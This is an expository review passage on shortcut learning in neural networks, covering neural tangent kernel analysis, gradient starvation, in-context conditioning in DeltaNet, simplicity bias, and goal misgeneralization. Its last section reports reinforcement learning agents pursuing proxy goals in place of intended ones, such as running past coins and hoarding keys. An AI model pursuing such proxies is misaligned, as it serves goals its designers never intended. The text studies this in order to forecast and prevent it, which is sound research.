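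### Shortcuts among the fastest patterns

The fast and slow phases of the two-cue example are a case of a more general result. A very wide network changes so little internally during training that it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The neural tangent kernel describes this behavior by measuring how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output for another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the examples, and under squared error the network learns each one independently, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue.

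The two-cue model has eigenvalues of 4.16 and 0.086. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is almost entirely cue A. The other pattern is close to zero when the cues agree and large when they disagree. It contains the information needed to tell the cues apart, but the model learns it 48 times more slowly than the first.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) used this approach to study shortcuts, spurious features that a network comes to rely on. It modeled the training data as clusters of points, most of which shared a biased attribute. In a linear network, the patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. Here the shortcut's advantage comes from its frequency. The eigenvalue also grows with the distance between a cluster's center and zero, which acts much like the size of a cue.

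Lim and colleagues also calculated which patterns influence the network after training has finished. If the cluster centers lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size:

π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its center from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. For two clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the data, both with m_k = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when σ² is 1, so the larger cluster has about five times the influence. When σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. Frequency has a lasting effect only when the data are noisy, for much the same reason that A kept some influence once noise blurred B.

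The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a pretrained image classifier, on two sets of photographs. In one, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background. In the other, the task was to identify blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. Labels based on the shortcut (background or gender) matched the patterns the kernel learns fastest better than the true labels did. The trained network's answers on new images were also closer to the shortcut labels.

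The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the predictions of trained networks instead of predicting the shortcut in advance, which weakens the result as evidence for forecasting. A separate test avoided this problem by adding a patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits. As the researchers enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, it aligned better with the kernel's fastest patterns. However, Lim and colleagues note that a larger m_k raises a pattern's eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the final decision, so the pattern a network learns fastest may not be the one it relies on most.

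### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two labels, the strength of an example's effect on the network equals the probability the network gives to the wrong label. This strength is 0.5 when the network is 50% confident in the correct label and 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Once one feature is enough to classify an example correctly and confidently, the network learns almost nothing about other features from that example.

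*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". The paper suggested that the effect helps networks generalize by making them ignore the peculiarities of individual examples, but also stops them from learning rare but very informative features.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a theorem about a simplified network. They define a feature's strength using the same kind of analysis as the kernel studies, which treats a network's features as directions in its parameters. One feature starves another if strengthening it reduces the fully trained network's response to the other. They proved that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and learning about one affects learning about the other. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, two possible labels and a penalty on large weights. Because the theorem describes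 the end of training, the effect is more than a delay in learning and resembles overshadowing.

In a small experiment, a slight change to the data changed which features a network used. The researchers trained a two-layer network to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the researchers moved the points slightly to open a narrow vertical gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer, using several standard ways of preventing overfitting, and switching to Adam did not change this, so Adam's resistance to simplicity bias has limits.

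Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. It adds (c/2)ŷ² to the error for each example, where c sets the strength of the penalty. The network then gains little from becoming more confident about an example it already classifies correctly, so it continues to learn other features from that example. In the simplified network, the terms that couple the features cancel out.

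One test of spectral decoupling used images of handwritten digits with added color. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of a digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Color matched the label for 80% of the images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other half, but for only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. With spectral decoupling, the score rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without color.

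The network still learned color when trained with spectral decoupling. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, which means that both had learned the misleading rule. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less certain of its answers than the ordinary network, which was almost completely certain, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color when it was present. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, where learning to follow the arrows is a problem only if the network doesn't also learn chess.

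In a second test, a network classified hair color in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the worst results from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

These results do not show that starvation caused all of the original reliance on the spurious feature. In the digit experiment, color was more predictive than shape during training, so a network with no bias toward easy features could also have learned to rely on color. The researchers also used the test data to choose that experiment's settings, which they acknowledge would not usually be possible.

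Lim and colleagues found a further limit to the remedy. Under squared error, a penalty on the output shrinks every feature's contribution by the same factor, so it doesn't change which feature determines the output when features point to different answers. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty makes a linear network behave like one trained on squared error, which can still favor the shortcut. Overconfidence is therefore only one cause of shortcut learning, since a network can also come to rely on a feature because it is frequent or because competing features are noisy.

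### Conditioning within a prompt

The results so far concern learning during training, which changes a model's weights. A language model can also learn within a prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt pairs an invented word with a meaning, the model can use that meaning later in the same prompt. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) studies this second kind of learning.

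Most language models are transformers, which use attention to retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. Standard attention, or softmax attention, keeps every earlier item and retrieves those most similar to the current one. Linear attention instead combines the earlier items into a memory of fixed size. For each item, it stores a link between a key, which acts as the cue, and a value, which acts as the outcome.

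Linear transformers differ in how they update this memory. The simplest version adds each new link regardless of what the memory already predicts, so cues cannot compete. Another version, DeltaNet, first calculates what the memory predicts for the key and then stores only a correction. Qiao showed that DeltaNet's update matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term.

Qiao calculated how each update rule would respond to conditioning experiments, then ran similar experiments on small trained transformers that had not encountered conditioning experiments during training. Blocking scores range from 0 (no blocking) to 1 (complete blocking). The calculated scores and the transformers' scores come from different tests, so only the order of the rules can be compared between the two columns.

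| Update rule | Blocking, calculated | Blocking, trained | Response lost to extinction, calculated | Response lost to extinction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear attention | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Linear attention with forgetting | 0.00 | 0.01 | 18% | at most 0.4% |
| DeltaNet | 0.94 | 0.26 | 97% | 14% |
| DeltaNet with Pearce-Hall attention | 1.00 | 0.28 | 100% | 12% |
| Softmax attention | 0.00 | 0.01 | 50% | 94% |

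Only the rules that correct errors produced clear blocking. For DeltaNet with an update rate r, the calculated score is 1 − (1 − r)^p, where p is the number of trials with the first cue alone. With r = 0.3 and p = 8, this gives 0.94. The score rises with p and does not depend on the number of joint trials, which agrees with Kamin's findings that a short first stage made blocking only partial and that additional joint trials did not reduce it. In Gated DeltaNet, a version that also forgets, blocking weakens as the joint trials continue, because the memory of the first cue fades while the second cue is still gaining strength.

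The calculations show the same division for overshadowing. In DeltaNet, a weaker cue trained alongside a stronger one reached about 14% of the strength it would have reached alone, compared with 99% in simple linear attention.

Blocking was weaker in the trained models mainly because their internal representations of the cues were more complex than the calculation assumes. The representations overlapped, and the representation of two cues together was not the sum of the two separate ones. Both properties affect how much error the cues share. Blocking still appeared when Qiao made the cues more similar.

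Extinction is a less reliable sign of error correction. DeltaNet's response fell by 14% after extinction trials, but it also fell by 9% when unrelated pairs replaced those trials, so much of the loss was not due to extinction. Softmax attention lost 94% of its response without using an error-correcting update, but it had not erased the original association. When Qiao trained an association in one context, extinguished it in another and tested it in the first, much of the response returned in softmax models, while most of the error-correcting models showed no comparable recovery. The softmax result resembles cases in which an animal has learned something but does not show it.

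Another experiment distinguishes DeltaNet from a model that finds the best fit to everything in the prompt. The prompt first pairs cues A and B together with an outcome, then pairs A alone with the same outcome. The later trials suggest that A was also responsible for the outcome in the earlier ones, so the best-fit model reduces its response to B from 0.5 to nearly zero. DeltaNet leaves that response at 0.5 if the cues' representations do not overlap, because it corrects only the links for cues that are present. Ordinary training of the weights can come closer to the best-fit result, since it usually mixes the examples and repeats them many times.

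None of this shows that gradient descent produces blocking in a language model's weights. Gradient descent trained both DeltaNet and a model with simple linear attention, but the linear attention model shows almost no blocking. DeltaNet's blocking comes from an update that its designers built into the architecture. Evidence from a model of the brain also suggests that blocking depends on the update rule. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) simulated a network whose connections change to reduce prediction errors. This network showed blocking and overshadowing, while networks with rules that strengthen connections between neurons active at the same time failed to learn general associations.

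Qiao's trained models had only one or two layers. Some large language models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax attention with error-correcting linear attention, but Qiao has not tested them for the same effects. In such a model, a correction late in a prompt might overwrite an earlier association in one layer while another layer retains it.

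## Simple and complex features in networks trained from scratch

In the two-cue example, each feature was a single number in the input, so the cues could differ only in size and reliability. Real features also differ in how much a network must compute to use them. A network can detect the color of a background from a few pixels, but it must combine many pixels to detect the shape of a bird. Gradient descent tends to learn simple functions of the input before complex ones, or instead of them. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They usually study it by training networks from random weights, so that no earlier training has made either feature easier to use.

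### Early evidence

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared a deep image classifier with networks of two, four and six layers at many points in the classifier's training. The results suggested that a shallow network can account for nearly everything the classifier has learned about the labels early in training, but that deeper networks are needed to do so later. The classifier also kept the simpler functions when it began to overfit. The paper measured complexity by number of layers, but noted that the correct measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

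Other work ranks patterns by the statistics needed to detect them. According to *Position* (2026), *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) found that networks first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later patterns that involve three or more values. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that image generators also learn pairwise patterns before more complex ones.

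People show a similar bias toward simple rules. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to classify pictures of bugs that varied in body pattern, antennae and wings. A simple rule based on one of these features correctly classified six of the eight bugs. Two-layer networks trained on the same sequences of trials also favored this rule.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

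In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that networks may learn a simple feature and never use the more complex ones. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two labels using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all its positive values go with one label and all its negative values with the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the labels alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

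One dataset had a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.50, while shuffling all 49 others left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks learned the 5-slab features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

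The networks could also use nonlinear features. When the data combined one 5-slab feature with many 7-slab features, they relied entirely on the 5-slab one.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect in images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs when trained on them alone.

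The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each 7-slab feature could predict all of them. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and shuffling the 7-slab features barely changed their accuracy. This seems to contradict the two-cue example, in which the model eventually learned the better cue from the examples that the easy cue got wrong. The difference may be that these networks could memorize such examples. They classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had fitted most of those whose labels the linear feature could not predict, without learning a rule that worked on new examples. That left little error from which to learn the 7-slab features.

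### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Each of their artificial examples contained two numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they set the shortcut's predictivity at or below that. They placed each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied it by an amplification factor. Raising this factor made the feature larger without changing its predictivity.

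The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would give the shortcut some weight. The researchers therefore measured how far a network departed from the ideal. They gave it 900 test inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly, and calculated:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(s_i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(c_i)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

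Here n is the number of test inputs, s_i and c_i are the shortcut and core features of input i, and ŷ_i is the label the network chose, coded as 1 or 0. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature.

When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the shortcut if it was amplified. With enough amplification, they favored the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For example, they were clearly biased toward an 85% predictive shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased.

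Networks with only linear operations showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. The linear result is consistent with the two-cue example, where the larger cue had more influence early in training but did not determine the final solution.

A calculation for very wide two-layer networks finds that a nonlinear network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average value from zero within each class. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28 and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network would favor the weaker predictor if it had only about 1.24 times the amplification. The calculation uses several approximations and the difference it finds is very subtle, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

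ResNet-18 was also trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors predicted the label. The network favored the circle when the circle was larger, even if the circle's color was less predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its color improved accuracy on birds shown against a misleading background.

The hypothesis passes one of its tests here, because making a feature easier to detect changed which one the networks relied on.

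### A shortcut beside an XOR rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes mathematically how a simple feature can keep a network from learning a harder one. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so no linear model can learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority group, a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

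The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. All the weights start small, with a scale of θ. Every training step uses new examples, so the network cannot memorize them.

At the start of training, some neurons push the prediction the wrong way because their weight on the shortcut and their output weight have opposite signs. Gradient descent corrects this in a very short first phase of about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

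The two weights then reinforce each other. If s is the size of a neuron's weight on the shortcut and g is the size of its weight on the XOR signal, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each step changes them as follows:

Δs ≈ η(s + θ)

Δg is at most about η(g + θ/√d)

Both weights can grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets an extra push about √d times as large, or 10 times if d is 100. After roughly (log log d)/η steps, the network follows the shortcut on almost every input. By then the shortcut has grown faster than the signal but has not slowed the signal's growth.

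Suppression begins in the next phase, which takes up most of training. Let m be the average margin, a measure of how strongly the network favors the correct label on majority examples. On minority examples, it favors the wrong label about as strongly. The shortcut now grows according to:

Δs ≈ ηs(1 − λ − ψ(m)), where ψ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

As m increases, ψ(m) approaches 1 and the shortcut's growth slows. The upper bound on the signal's growth also shrinks, roughly in proportion to e^(−m). The majority examples now produce almost no error, as in gradient starvation. The minority examples still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

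LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. This holds even after about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Shah and colleagues had proved a related result for a simpler dataset in which both features always predicted the label correctly.

The theorem does not rule out the network eventually learning XOR. If λ stays fixed as d increases, the shortcut stops growing when ψ(m) = 1 − λ, where the network's confidence matches the shortcut's true reliability. In simulations with larger minority groups, the shortcut's weights then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps. With a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

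For a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated when the signal overtakes the shortcut:

τ = ln(√m* / g₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)m*), where m* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, counted from when the shortcut has settled, and g₀ is the size of the signal at that moment. If g₀ is 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Minority share of the data | Time until the signal overtakes the shortcut |
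|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

In this model, a feature that is never learned would have been learned late if training had continued long enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved that this holds for a whole network.

### How long the shortcut delays the core feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already measured this delay in experiments. Many of its tasks used parity, which asks whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is odd or even. XOR is a parity of two inputs, and parities of more inputs are much harder to learn. In one task, the core feature was a parity of ten inputs. The spurious feature, a parity of four other inputs, matched the label 90% of the time.

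The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or more reliable. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still caused a substantial delay. Reliability had little effect up to a certain level, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Even when the spurious feature was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

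Part of the theory explains the size of the delay. Once one part of the network predicts as well as it can from the spurious feature, the push toward the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) of what it would be without the correlation, where p is how often the spurious feature matches the label. The fraction is 96% when p is 0.6, 36% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. It falls slowly at first and steeply later, which fits the threshold that Qiu and colleagues observed.

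The networks in these experiments kept receiving new examples during training, unlike those of Shah and colleagues. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance. The number of examples that contradict a shortcut may therefore matter as well as their share of the data, because a network can memorize a few exceptions.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the neurons that had learned the spurious feature mostly kept it, while other neurons gradually learned the core feature. If the spurious feature was highly reliable, the network retained it even after learning the core feature, because the spurious feature still slightly increased confidence on most examples. If the spurious feature was right only about 60% of the time, the network gradually lost it. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division of neurons in their simulations.

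### Learned but unused features

A network that fails whenever the features disagree may not have learned the harder feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. The shuffling test can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the network's outputs. A better test is to freeze every layer except the last and train a new last layer on examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. If the new layer predicts the labels accurately, the frozen layers already contained usable information about the harder feature.

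*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applied this test to a ResNet-20 classifier trained from random weights. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The halves agreed in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

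When the halves always agreed in training, the network had 0% accuracy on its worst group of images in which they disagreed. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, the network could identify the bottom half, once its last layer was replaced, almost as accurately as a network trained without the top digit. The original network had therefore learned much more about the harder feature than its answers showed.

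The case of perfect agreement is more complicated, because layers that have learned to recognize zeros and ones might also help with other images. To check this, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone and then gave it a new last layer for the bottom images. It reached 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, where guessing would give 50%. The network trained on complete images did clearly better only on sevens and nines, where it reached 99%. For clothing and vehicles, it shows no sign of having learned anything specific about the harder feature.

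This largely reconciles the result with that of Shah and colleagues, who used vehicles and had the easy and hard features agree in every example. If no example contradicts an easy feature, a network may not learn a much harder one. Contradictions in even 1% of examples can be enough for the network to learn the harder feature, though not necessarily to rely on it. A network that learns the harder feature without relying on it resembles the rats whose response to an overshadowed light grew after their response to the tone was extinguished.

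Training methods that protect against shortcuts may also work by changing the weight given to features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimizes error on the worst-performing group. On photographs of land and water birds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and the other method scored 90.6%. Retraining the last layer of each network brought the scores to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. The two networks had learned about equally good features, and the second method had only combined them better. But both networks had already trained on a large image collection, so they may have been able to recognize birds before the experiment.

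### Finding the exceptions early

If a network learns a shortcut first, its early mistakes should show which examples contradict the shortcut. Designers could then give those examples more weight without labeling them by hand.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can work in a two-layer network. During the first steps of training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size multiplied by its correlation with the label. The same calculation gave cue A its initial 12.8-fold advantage in the two-cue example, so the linear rule also briefly describes a nonlinear network. The outputs for majority and minority examples soon move apart. In a test with colored digits, color almost completely determined the network's output through the second pass over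 the data.

Yang and colleagues used this separation to group examples by the network's early outputs, then trained on examples from the smaller groups more often. Their method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 21.1% over earlier methods.

Early mistakes are less useful for finding minority examples when the spurious feature is not much easier to learn than the core one. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on a task based on "staircase" functions, in which learning each part of a function makes the next part easier. The networks learned the spurious and core features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also tested two methods for finding minority examples, including that of Yang and colleagues, on this task and on a harder image task. The overlap between the examples the methods selected and the true minority group stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and extra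 training on the selected examples did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

### Whether simplicity can be measured in advance

The hypothesis needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which feature the network learned first. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) provides one called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must discover at once to make progress. A parity of ten inputs has a leap of ten because no smaller set of those inputs gives any information about the label, while a staircase function has a leap of one because the network can add one input at a time. Abbe et al. conjecture that learning time grows as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the total number of inputs, and prove a version of this for one class of functions.

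*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) instead trains a network on each feature by itself, with the other features shuffled so they are useless. A feature counts as simpler if the network needs fewer examples to learn it. Kamin did something similar when he trained separate groups of rats on each cue.

| Source | A feature is simpler if | How to measure it |
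|---|---|---|
| *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* | A shallower network can learn it | Train shallower networks |
| *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* | It depends on lower-order statistics | Analyze the data |
| Shah and colleagues | Its boundary has fewer straight pieces | Inspect the boundary |
| Hermann and colleagues (availability) | It is larger or less deeply transformed in the input | Set it when creating the data |
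| Qiu and colleagues | Gradient descent learns it in less time | Use known results or train on it alone |
| Yang and colleagues | It has less noise relative to its size | Analyze the data |
| Abbe and colleagues | It has a smaller leap | Analyze the function |
| Marty and colleagues | A network needs fewer examples to learn it | Train on it alone |

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the notions of simplicity in use are not equivalent. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, both features were linear and so would be equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, yet networks favored the larger one. The leap is also too coarse for some cases. LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut has a leap of 1 and XOR has a leap of 2, but under the conjecture learning time grows at the same rate for both, even though the network learns the shortcut much sooner.

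*Position* raises the possibility that networks are actually biased toward frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in most data. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate even in artificial data, because a pattern with fewer conditions will often be more common. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, for example, each value of the shortcut occurs in half of the examples, while each combination of the two XOR inputs occurs in only a quarter.

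The best evidence that simplicity can support a forecast comes from Marty and colleagues. They treat a trained network as a way of compressing the labels. The total cost of a feature is:

L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule that uses the feature, estimated from the single-feature training. N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. The theory predicts that the network will rely on the feature with the lowest total, L + N × D. Suppose a color rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.1 extra bits per label. Color has the lower total until N reaches 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples, after which shape does.

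Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits whose color and shape both predicted the label. The predicted dataset sizes at which networks would switch features correlated with the actual sizes at 0.976, across settings that varied how complex or predictive the features were. In some tests, the more complex feature was the spurious one, a set of arbitrary watermarks that networks had to memorize. With more data, these networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, so simplicity bias had kept them using the intended feature when they had less data.

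This forecast is narrower than the hypothesis. It predicts which feature a network relies on after training on a dataset of a given size, not the order in which the network learns features during one training run. It also requires researchers to know the candidate features beforehand and be able to isolate each one, which is much easier for the color of a digit than for honesty.

How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose specially designed activation functions bias them toward complexity instead. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could make a complex feature easier to learn, because the network would already have some of the structure it needs. A ranking of features measured on networks with random weights may therefore not apply to a pretrained model.

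## Which goals reinforcement learning agents acquire

The networks described so far assigned a label to each input. A reinforcement learning agent instead takes a series of actions, such as steps through a maze, and training makes actions more likely when reward follows them. If a spurious feature always accompanies the intended goal in training, an agent that seeks the feature earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal. Researchers call this unintended goal a proxy.

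*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior and implies nothing about intentions. Under the paper's formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

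### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced its behavior a little.

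The agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The two learned different proxies from the same rewards, so a forecast that names a single proxy for the whole agent would be incomplete. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

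In a second game, a mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide a more frequent signal, as the keys may have.

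### How much contrary data changes the goal

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins across the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, widening the region where the cheese could appear also helped, but the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

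In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels had to separate the intended goal from a proxy for agents to learn the intended goal in three grid games. With ordinary training, the share was about 10% when the proxy was reaching a corner of the maze or collecting keys, and about 1% when it was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese.

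They also proved that training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy when only a small share of levels contradict it. If the return in each level ranges from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of levels contradict the proxy, an agent that pursues only the proxy averages at most α below the best possible return. If 1% of levels contradict the proxy and training accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best possible return, the proxy agent is acceptable. The proof shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely, because it does not model which acceptable agents training tends to find.

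The same researchers tried training methods that favor levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best return. In the corner game, these methods produced agents that sought the cheese even when only 1% of the levels in the original collection were contrary. The methods usually worked by making the agent practice on contrary levels more often, which suggests that the share of contrary levels in the agent's practice matters more than their share in the collection.

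Proxies can also be temporary. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar mouse through training on an open grid. In one setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The agent kept each strategy for some time, then quickly switched to the next.

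Elliott and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between regret (the shortfall from the best return) and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings perform almost equally well. It averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages, across 25 agents. In an idealized model of learning, a simple policy gives way to a more complex one after n* episodes, where:

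n* / ln n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

For example, if the complexities differ by 200 and the regrets by 0.1, n* is about 20,000. Rarer contrary episodes might halve the difference in regret, which would raise n* to about 43,000. Nobody has established how closely gradient descent follows this formula, and researchers can estimate the coefficients only from trained agents, so the formula doesn't yet provide a forecast.

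The order also varied. When a longer route reduced the reward only slightly, the agent often learned to seek the cheese without first learning to head for the corner. In one setting, only some agents skipped the corner stage, even though the agents differed in nothing but their random seed, the number that determines a training run's chance events.

### Color, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that color was more salient than shape.

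In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more complicated explanation. The agent had received shrunken images in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze where both objects were visible and their colors matched exactly. They trained over 1,000 agents in it and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

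The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Digital images store red, green and blue in separate channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent trained to reach a yellow line can find it using either channel. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks like the line it was trained to reach, while a red line on a black background is invisible. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred red lines and half preferred green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so much of the apparent preference for color or shape came from an arbitrary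 choice of channel.

The channels do not fully account for the agents' choices. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one useful channel, yet they also split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this result.

A forecast based only on the data and the training method must give the same answer for every seed. If half the seeds produce agents that prefer red and half produce agents that prefer green, such a forecast can be right about at most half of the agents, though it could still predict the proportions. An even split would have been a reasonable guess, because a pure yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels. The seed probably matters less when one feature is much easier to learn than its rivals. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across multiple seeds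 in each of their games.

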